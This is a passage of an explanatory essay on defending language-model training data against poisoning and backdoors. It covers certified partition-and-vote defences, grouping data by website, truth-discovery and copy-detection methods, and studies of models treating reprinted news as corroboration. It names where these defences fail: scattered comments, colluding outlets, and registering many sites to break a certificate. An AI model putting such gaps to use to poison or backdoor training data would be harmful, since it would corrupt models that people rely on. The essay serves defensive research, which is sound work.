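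Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest participants gain by sharing data even if some of the others are malicious, but whether they do depends on the constants in the bounds. Someone who knew that one of the five sources was honest could train on it alone, with a bound of 2·s(m) = 0.020, slightly better than the 0.022 for learning from all five. With ten sources and one corrupted, sharing gives a clearly better bound. A developer who downloads data from strangers usually doesn't know which sources are honest, so relying on a single source risks choosing a corrupted one.

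### Why the developer needs source labels

Most developers merge their sources before training. Konstantinov and colleagues proved that merging removes the protection of having several sources, even though the attacker is no stronger than when the sources are kept separate.

If the ambiguous road sign discussed earlier makes up an eighth of honest examples, four honest sources of 10,000 examples each contain about 5,000 correctly labeled copies in total. The attacker, who owns the fifth source, fills half of it with 5,000 wrongly labeled copies, so the two labels tie in the merged pool. But if the developer recorded which source each example came from, they can break the tie, because four sources use one label and only one uses the other.

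For any method that merges the sources first, there is a task on which its error exceeds α/(8(1 − α)), or about 0.031 for α = 0.2, with a probability of more than one in twenty. The constant is smaller than in Kearns and Li's result, but this lower bound doesn't fall with more data either. So a developer who deletes the record of which website each document came from can't compensate with a better training algorithm.

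Source labels are less useful when the sources are small. With only one example per source, the labels carry no information, and the developer effectively has a single pool. More generally, Konstantinov and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below α/(8m), no matter how many sources there are. Their upper bound shows a similar effect. In the last row of the table, going from five sources to 5,000, with a fifth still corrupted, almost removes the term for limited data but leaves the attacker's term at 0.012.

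The two results leave a wide gap. For m = 10,000 and α = 0.2, the proven minimum is 0.0000025, so an algorithm might exist that does much better than 0.012. If a developer adds honest sources while the number of corrupted ones stays the same, α falls and the extra sources help. The discouraging case is when corrupted sources multiply as fast as honest ones, which fairly describes parts of the web.

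A bigger problem for defending against backdoors is that all of these results concern the average error rate on honest inputs. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data, and at that share even Kearns and Li's error floor for a single pool is below two in a million. A backdoor whose trigger never occurs in honest text doesn't raise the average error at all, so a model could meet the multi-source guarantee and still have a backdoor.

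### Fifty models and a vote

A different method gives a guarantee for each individual answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. A hash of each example determines its part, so adding or removing other examples can't move it to a different one. Inserting or deleting one example therefore affects only one part and the model trained on it, which changes at most one vote on any answer.

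Suppose 50 models classify a picture, 31 vote for "cat", 12 vote for "dog", and the other seven are split among other labels. An attacker who wants "dog" to win does best by turning "cat" votes into "dog" votes, which narrows the lead by two each time. After nine such changes the vote is 22 to 21 and "cat" still wins. After ten it is 21 to 22. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the answer is safe against

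⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

insertions or deletions, with a small adjustment for ties. Here that is ⌊19/2⌋ = 9. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may hash into a different part. The same vote is thus certified against only four altered examples.

The certificate holds whatever the poison looks like, even if a single bad example gives the attacker full control of a model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data.

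Accuracy falls because each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten categories, show that the loss can be large.

| Models | Pictures per model | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that half the test pictures withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
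| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

The certificate can never exceed half the number of models, so more models allow a larger lead in principle. But on CIFAR-10, adding models soon makes them so weak that they stop agreeing. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, 1,200 models reached 95.9% accuracy, and the predictions for half of the test pictures were safe against 448 changes to the training data.

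*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each example in several models according to a set plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if the most efficient learning method needs n clean examples to get an answer right, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture is true, partition-and-vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so there may not be much more to gain. It would also mean that answers are easier to poison when they take more clean examples to learn.

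### Dividing the data by website

A certificate against nine bad documents offers little protection if one website can supply thousands. The same problem arises in federated learning, in which many phones or organisations train a shared model without handing over their data. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that one malicious participant can poison any number of its own examples, which makes a limit on bad examples meaningless.

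Cao and colleagues' solution, which extends *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), divides the participants instead of the examples. In one version, a hash of each participant's ID assigns it to a group, and each group trains its own model. A malicious participant can then corrupt only its own group's model, however much poison it contributes. They spread the MNIST training data over 1,000 participants in 500 groups. With 100 malicious participants, they could still certify an accuracy of at least 81% against any attack.

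If the method were applied to the web, the vote of 31 to 12 would be certified against nine malicious websites of any size. This would hold whether they added pages or altered old ones, because a site stays in the same group when its contents change. How much this helps depends on how the attacker spreads the poisoned data. The table assumes 50 models.

| Bad material | Models affected if a hash of each document decides | Models affected if a hash of each website decides |
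|---|---|---|
| 495 pages from the Nepenthes tarpit | practically all | 1 |
| 1.5 million template articles in the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia | all | 1 |
| 250 comments on 250 different websites | practically all | practically all |

Dividing the training data by website works well against a tarpit or a single lapsed domain. It gives no protection against comments that one attacker scatters across many honest websites, because each comment is grouped with the site it appears on. To limit the attacker to one vote, a developer would have to know that one person or program had posted all the comments.

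The second row also has a problem. If Egyptian Arabic text comes mostly from one Wikipedia edition, then most of the other 49 models have learned little of the language and can't usefully outvote the one trained on the bad articles. Grouping by user account would limit the two mass translators to two votes, but the remaining accounts wrote less than 5% of the edition.

### Where the web departs from the theory

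Konstantinov and colleagues assume that honest sources differ only by chance. Websites such as a medical journal, a football forum and a Greenlandic newspaper differ far more than chance would explain, so an algorithm that keeps only sources close to the majority might well discard the newspaper.

In 2026, Tian, Li and Avella Medina, in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*, worked out what such differences cost. They measure how far the learned parameters are from the best ones for the honest and corrupted sources' original data together. In the notation used above, and up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee an error smaller than

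√(d/(Nm)) + √α·h + α/√m,

where d is the number of parameters and h is the typical difference between one source and the average. The first and last terms vanish as the sources grow, but √α·h stays. An attacker can pose as an honest source that happens to be unusual, and no amount of data reveals the pretence. With 1% of the sources corrupted, √α is 0.1, so the attacker can still cause an error of about a tenth of the natural difference between sources. At 20% it is nearly half.

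They also found a weakness in filters that score each source and drop the worst, citing Konstantinov and colleagues' filter as an example. When a model has many parameters, even an honest source is some distance from the truth by chance. Corrupted sources can each hide a shift of that size, and if they all shift in the same direction, the shifts add up. In the worst case, the damage is √d times the last term of the formula, or a thousand times that term for a model with a million parameters.

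Tian and colleagues' algorithm searches all the sources together for such a shared direction, and it comes close to the theoretical minimum in a wide range of cases. It relies on a loss function that is bowl-shaped near the best parameters, which a large language model generally doesn't have. *Robust Multi-Source Domain Adaptation under Label Shift* (Xu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) allows a narrower kind of difference, in which sources contain the same categories in different proportions and some of their data is contaminated. That fits hospitals with different mixes of patients better than it fits websites.

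The theory also needs a limit on the number of bad sources, and on the web an attacker can register more. Cao and colleagues rely on IDs that participants can't change after registration, but they acknowledge that an attacker could use one powerful computer to simulate many phones. Creating many websites is no harder. Each of the Pravda network's sites would count as a separate source, and ten sites in ten different groups would be enough to break a certificate that covers only nine. Grouping sites by owner would help only where the owners identify themselves truthfully. None of the work from 2025 and 2026 described here solves this problem.

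An attacker also needs a majority only among the sites that cover the chosen subject, and there may be very few of them.

Sources also differ enormously in size, but Konstantinov et al. and Tian et al. give every source the same number of examples. In the Olmo team's training mix, web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supplied 0.04%. If one model were trained on each collection and each model had one vote, a model trained on a tiny share of the tokens would count as much as one trained on most of them. If votes were weighted by size, the Common Crawl model would always outvote the others combined.

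Splitting Common Crawl into groups of websites gives more even parts and protects against a few bad sites. It does not protect against an intruder at Common Crawl, who could change pages in every group. Only collections with separate crawlers and storage would guard against that intruder. Who counts as a source therefore depends on whose failure the developer is worried about.

### What voting costs in a language model

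Training 50 models, each on a fiftieth of the data, takes no more computation than training one model of the same size on all of it. The extra computation comes when the models are used, because all 50 have to run for every answer.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, measured this protection in an agent that chooses among software tools. They divided 50,000 examples of tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model on each. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the dataset, to make the agent call a different valid tool. The models' vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3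 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would bring it back down but would require much more hardware. A version that fine-tuned only the last three layers was about six times as fast, but its accuracy was 54% and the median lower bound fell from 249 examples to 163.

Free text is harder to certify than a choice of tool, which is close to classification, because each word depends on the ones before it and the models have to agree again at every step. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies of an OLMo model on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences. With the best voting method they tried, the certificate covered on average only the first eight tokens of an answer against a single change to the dataset, and less than one token against nine changes. Ruling out a particular harmful text is easier than ruling out any change to the answer, and those certificates covered about 20 tokens against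 one change to the dataset and nine tokens against nine changes.

Voting can also help where the certificate gives no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data with a published attack built around targets such as Tesla. With that much poison, nearly all of the 20 parts must have contained some, so no answer could be certified. Yet for the Tesla target, the attack's success rate on OLMo fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one existing attack, whose designers hadn't tried to defeat a vote.

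Like the proofs of fine-tuning, these certificates don't cover a backdoor in the pretrained model, which all the copies share. To protect pretraining in the same way, a developer would have to divide the pretraining data and train every model from scratch.

A rough calculation suggests why nobody appears to have done this for a large language model. A certificate against 250 inserted documents requires a lead of about 500 votes, so it takes at least 500 models that nearly all agree. By the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens. Split among 500 models, that is 520 million tokens each, enough for 26 million parameters, less than a quarter of the size of the smallest GPT-2. Models that small write poor text and would rarely agree on it. A developer who wants one large model can still use source labels before training to drop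 or down-weight suspicious sites, or to check whether separate sources support the same claim, but this doesn't provide a certificate for the model's answers.

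## When do several reports count as several sources?

Carlini and colleagues suggested that a client could trust an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many sites instead of one. They left the idea to future work without testing it, but it would have stopped their own attack on LAION-400M if each false pair appeared on only one site.

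The rule is weak because it counts websites, and content is easy to copy from one site to another. Someone who can put a picture and caption on one site can usually put them on twenty. A comment that a program posts on 250 blogs would also satisfy the rule.

*Corroboration* requires independent sources, meaning sources that gathered their information separately. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tests for independence by tracing each page's support for a claim to its "evidence root". Two newspapers that print the same press release share a root, but two reporters who each interviewed a witness do not. The coati's false nickname appeared in several newspapers, but they all shared one root.

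It also matters whether a developer looks for agreement before or after removing duplicates. The Olmo team's pipeline deletes exact copies, and afterward a page that a hundred sites reprinted looks much like one that appeared once.

### Three copies against two sources

Database researchers have studied this problem for years. They call it *truth discovery*, working out the right answer when sources disagree. *Integrating Conflicting Data*, a 2009 conference paper by Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, gives an example in which five websites list the employers of five researchers. Site A is always right. Sites D and E copied from C, and E added a mistake of its own.

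| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

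A majority vote gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because C and its two copies outvote everyone else.

An obvious improvement is to give more weight to accurate sites. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, assume that each question has n wrong answers and that a site which errs is equally likely to give any of them. A vote from a site with accuracy a then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by

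n·a/(1 − a).

If only sites A, B and C vote on Carey's employer, with n = 5 and accuracies of 0.97, 0.6 and 0.4, the weights are about 162 for UC Irvine, 7.5 for AT&T, 3.3 for BEA, and 1 for each of the three possible employers that no site named. The probability of UC Irvine is 162 divided by the total of about 176, or 92%.

Nobody knows the accuracies in advance, so the program starts by treating all sites as equally accurate. It finds the most likely answers, uses them to estimate each site's accuracy, and repeats. When some sites copy others, this can make the results worse. After a majority vote among the five sites, C and D agree with the winning answer every time, while A, the only site without a mistake, agrees only twice. A therefore appears to be 40% accurate, and its vote counts for less in the next round.

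The program therefore has to look for copying too, and shared mistakes are the best evidence of it. A question has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two sites that work separately will often agree when they are right but seldom make the same error. Let ε be the chance that a site errs and c the share of a copier's answers that it copied. Each comparison between two sites multiplies the odds that one copied the other by

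- 1 + cε/(1 − ε) if they share a correct answer,
- 1 − c + cn/ε if they share a wrong answer, and
- 1 − c if they disagree.

With ε = 0.2, c = 0.8 and n = 5, these factors are 1.2, 20.2 and 0.2. Sites C and D share two correct answers and three wrong ones, which multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2² × 20.2³, or about 12,000. Sites A and B share three correct answers and disagree twice, which multiplies the odds by 0.07.

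A copier may still have checked some answers or found them itself, so the program counts a fraction 1 − c of its vote, here 0.2. Wisconsin's support for DeWitt then falls from three votes to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, and Microsoft Research wins with two. Google wins Halevy's row in the same way. In Carey's row, BEA still leads UC Irvine by 1.4 votes to one, so the program also needs the accuracy weights. UC Irvine then wins because site A, which lists it, is right about the other four researchers, while C is right about only two.

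This calculation used the correct answers to find the copiers, but a real program doesn't have them. It estimates the answers, the sources' accuracy and the copying together, repeatedly, until the estimates settle. The first round must already allow for copying, or the copied site will look accurate by the second. Sometimes the estimates never settle, and the program stops when it detects them switching back and forth.

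The method works best against sites that copy a lot. If an attacker plants one falsehood on ten otherwise unrelated sites, each pair of sites shares only one mistake, and two honest disagreements between them are enough to cancel that evidence.

### Bookshops, share prices and flights

Dong and colleagues tried the method on 877 online bookshops that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Li, Dong and colleagues (2015), in *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, compared share data across 55 websites and flight times across 38, using data from 2011. They took the airlines' own sites as correct for flights. For shares, they had to use a benchmark that was itself a vote among five popular financial sites.

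| Method | Book authors | Share data | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% | 90.8% | 86.4% |
| Majority vote without the known copiers | not tested | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| Program estimates accuracy and copying | 89% | 89.2% | 94.3% |
| Program receives measured accuracy and known copying | not tested | 95.8% | 96.0% |

Leaving out the known copiers improved the simple vote more for flights than for stock data, because more of the flight sites that shared data were inaccurate. In one group of four sites with identical data, only 53% of the values were right. Several methods that weighted sites by estimated accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote on flights, for the same reason that site A looked bad in the small example.

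The program did worse than a simple vote on stock data. Li and colleagues explain that it treated slightly different figures as errors. When two sites both gave a number very close to the right one, it counted this as a shared mistake and found copying where there was none. When the team gave it a list of the copying they had confirmed and the measured accuracy of each site, it beat every other method. A provenance record of where a site gets its data would supply part of that information directly.

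The number of books a shop listed was a poor guide to the quality of its listings. Ten bookshops each seemed to have been copied by more than ten others, and these ten listed 460 books on average, compared with 28 for all shops. A majority vote among the ten alone got only 58% of the books right.

### Scoring 119 million pages

Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) applied truth discovery to the open web in *Knowledge-Based Trust*. Sixteen programs had extracted 2.8 billion simple facts, each a subject, a property and a value (such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA"), from more than two billion pages. The team estimated how often each source was right, scoring 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

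The extraction programs made far more mistakes than the pages did. In the paper's example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two say Kenyan and two don't mention it, but five extraction programs, two of them poor, produce twelve readings for each country. The team therefore estimated separately whether a page makes a claim and whether the claim is true. Otherwise a good site would get a bad score because a program misread it.

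The trustworthiness scores measured something different from popularity. The team examined 100 sites that scored above 0.9 and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how other pages link to a page. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trustworthiness.

Knowledge-Based Trust did not check for copying, so it could count sites that repeat one another as independent agreement. Dong and colleagues call copy detection among billions of web sources an open problem. Comparing every pair among 5.6 million websites would take nearly 16 trillion comparisons. An attacker could also copy a thousand true facts to get a good score, then add a false one.

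Most training data is prose, which adds another difficulty. A sentence that praises a car or explains how to configure a server often has no single correct value that other sites could confirm.

### Reprints in the news

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) measured how common copies are in news and tested whether language models mistake them for confirmation. The study used 200,000 English articles published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019. A program broke the start of each article into overlapping runs of five words and linked two articles from different outlets if they shared at least 60% of these runs.

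It found a near-copy elsewhere for 18.9% of the articles. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and must have missed many copies. The team labelled 150 of the linked pairs with help from an AI assistant. News agencies accounted for 52, newspapers with the same owner for 40, syndicated material for 22, press releases for eight, and an aggregator for one. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login notices.

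The team then asked four language models to judge 80 false claims about invented people, such as where someone was born. When given no report, the models accepted almost none of the claims. The table shows how often they accepted the claims after reading reports from invented newspapers.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labelled as one wire story |
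|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Adding two more copies of the same sentence greatly changed how often Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted a claim, but a note explaining that all three were reprints had very little effect. The newspaper names also affected acceptance. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%.

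Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most false claims after a single unlabelled report. When the false claims carried the note, it rejected all of them, but it also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the same note. An incorrect label could therefore make such a model reject genuine news.

Both smaller models accepted a claim less often when it appeared in ten copies than in three, and the team couldn't fully explain why. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that most models give exact repetitions much less weight than separate messages. Repeating a claim in different wording may be the more serious problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted reworded claims every time, and *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which paraphrases of one argument outweighed documents that offered distinct support.

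### One report per chain

Metales and colleagues then simulated a small model that keeps learning from the news. It received true claims and lies over 30 days, and a rule or a judge decided which ones it should learn. Each copied lie came as one original report and ten copies. Half of the true claims came from a single source.

Requiring three reports was a disaster, because it let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring two separate chains of copies did better but still let in 57% of the copied lies. The program recognised a lightly edited copy 92% of the time, so the chance that it missed at least one of ten was

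1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57,

and each copy it missed looked like a new source. An attacker could improve the odds simply by sending more copies.

Showing a judge only the earliest report from each chain worked better. Across the four judges, this lowered the acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and for true claims by at most 4.2 points. The benefit was smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to accept the first report anyway.

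Removing copies helped because it changed the judge's decision. Once the judge had accepted a claim, repeating it in the training data made little difference. The small model learned 86% of the lies about invented people when trained on every copy and 83% when trained on each claim once. Deduplication alone would therefore have done little to keep these lies out of the model.

### Reworded copies and colluding outlets

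The text comparison can miss copies that a language model has rewritten. The team had three models rewrite 200 articles each, and the program linked none of the 600 rewrites to their originals.

The team's answer was to look for new information instead of new words. A rewrite usually keeps the names, numbers and quotations of the original, while a reporter who has covered the same event separately tends to bring in others. If E(o) is the set of such items in the earlier report and E(r) the set in the later one, the novelty of the later report is

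N = (number of items in E(r) that are missing from E(o)) / (number of items in E(r)).

A report with N below 0.4 counts as a copy. This threshold caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, and 74% when phi4 was instructed to add invented details. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists often add names and figures.

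For the final test, the team inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both detection methods on them.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewritten articles | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
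| Lies from colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The figures for copied articles are too favourable, because the team had used the same text comparison to find those chains. The figures for rewrites don't have this problem, so they are better evidence. With the method, phi4's acceptance rate for true claims fell by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2's fell by 10 points, because repetition had been leading it to accept true claims too.

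Colluding outlets remain an unsolved problem. If two newspapers agree to publish the same lie and each writes its own article, there is no copy to detect. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at who owns an outlet, which agency it credits and when it publishes, but they have not tested this. Even perfect copy detection would leave a judge with two dishonest sources, much as the guarantees for learning from several sources fail without an honest majority.

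The same weakness affects search tools that answer a question from each retrieved page separately and then combine the answers. This limits one bad page to one vote, but ten copies of it get ten votes unless the tool groups them first. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* mentions a proposal to give clusters of copies less weight when combining answers.

### Reports that are partly independent

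A reporter who rewrites an agency story may also phone a witness. The article then depends on the agency but adds something, and a program that counts the two reports as one throws the addition away. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for this. If k reports are equally reliable and their errors are normally distributed with correlation ρ, they are worth

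k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent reports. Ten reports count as ten if ρ = 0 and as one if ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.5 they are worth 1.8, and no number of further reports would bring the total above two.

Shao and colleagues tested how a model responds when told to count each source once. Their puzzles had two sources with three reports each, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Because the prompt gave all the probabilities, the team could calculate the correct answer exactly. In one version, the reports from a source shared a label but their errors were independent, so all three should have received full weight.

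Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost exactly in all 744 of these puzzles, and it made their answers worse. It also made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse, but it helped that model by about as much when the reports were exact copies. Whether to count a source once therefore depends on how its reports are related, which a developer often can't tell from the finished text alone.

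The Cochrane Handbook, a guide to reviewing clinical evidence, advises reviewers to link all publications about one trial but keep the useful information from each, according to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026). For web data, this would mean storing the links between copies instead of deleting all but the earliest report.

### Grading everyone who handled a claim

Islamic scholars faced a similar problem many centuries ago with hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. They recorded the chain of people who had passed on each report and graded every narrator for honesty and precision. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts this method for software that collects and rewrites factual claims.

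Each claim carries a list of everything it passed through, such as a textbook, a program that extracted the text and a model that summarised it. This chain normally gets the grade of its weakest link, and a gap in the record also lowers the grade. Support from a separate chain can raise the grade, up to a limit. Because a reliable chain can still deliver a false claim, the system also checks the content independently. It sends contradictions to a human.

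Raja tested the system on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks after deliberately corrupting some of them. The system set aside every claim that had passed through a handler with a failing grade. It used audits to grade three of the four handlers. The fourth and worst, an old extraction program that corrupted 18% of what it handled, appeared too rarely in the audited data to be graded. In a comparison with another method, the system released no corrupted claims, but it never released more than 4.8% of all claims, mainly because the content checker couldn't verify most real prose.

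The test of corroboration used English Wikipedia and Simple English Wikipedia. The system raised the grade in all 603 matching cases and correctly did not raise it in eight control cases. But Simple English articles are often simplified versions of the English ones, and Raja cautions that the test validates the mechanics of corroboration and is not a clean test of independence.

A second test used more independent sources, textbooks by different authors and publishers, and the system raised the grade in all 104 cases. But this time there were no control cases in which it should have refused. The system decides whether two chains are independent by comparing their handlers, model families and original sources, so two textbooks that repeat the same old mistake would pass.

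### Facts that only one source knows

Requiring corroboration discards true information that only one source reports. Original photographs often appear on a single website, with a caption that appears nowhere else. The rule that Carlini and colleagues suggested would discard these photographs and keep pictures that many sites reuse, such as product photos and agency pictures. The researchers did not measure how much of LAION-400M the rule would keep.

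Metales and colleagues measured the loss in their simulation by varying the share of true claims that had only one source. The rule requiring two chains accepted 80% of true claims when a fifth of them had only one source, 50% when half did, and 22% when four fifths did. It also accepted more than 40% of the copied lies in every case. Showing phi4 one report per chain reduced acceptance of true claims by only 1 to 2.6 percentage points at the single-source shares for which the team reports this loss. Most of the loss therefore came from requiring corroboration rather than from removing copies.

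A single source may also have the best information. Li and colleagues examined 20 errors that their best method made on flight data. In seven of them, more than half of the websites gave the wrong value, while the airline's own site and at most three others gave the right one. A developer who knows that a page belongs to the airline has a good reason to overrule the majority.

A two-source rule could remove much of the correct text in small languages. In the Greenlandic Wikipedia, it would remove the invented words, but probably also much of the correct Greenlandic, because there is so little other text to confirm it.

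It seems better to use corroboration to settle disagreements than to decide which data to include. Truth discovery already works this way, since it accepts a claim that nobody contradicts. But it therefore also accepts a lie on a subject no one else has written about. Counting sources can't distinguish that lie from a fact that only one source reports, so the developer has to judge the source itself, by its record on other subjects or by whether it was in a position to know.
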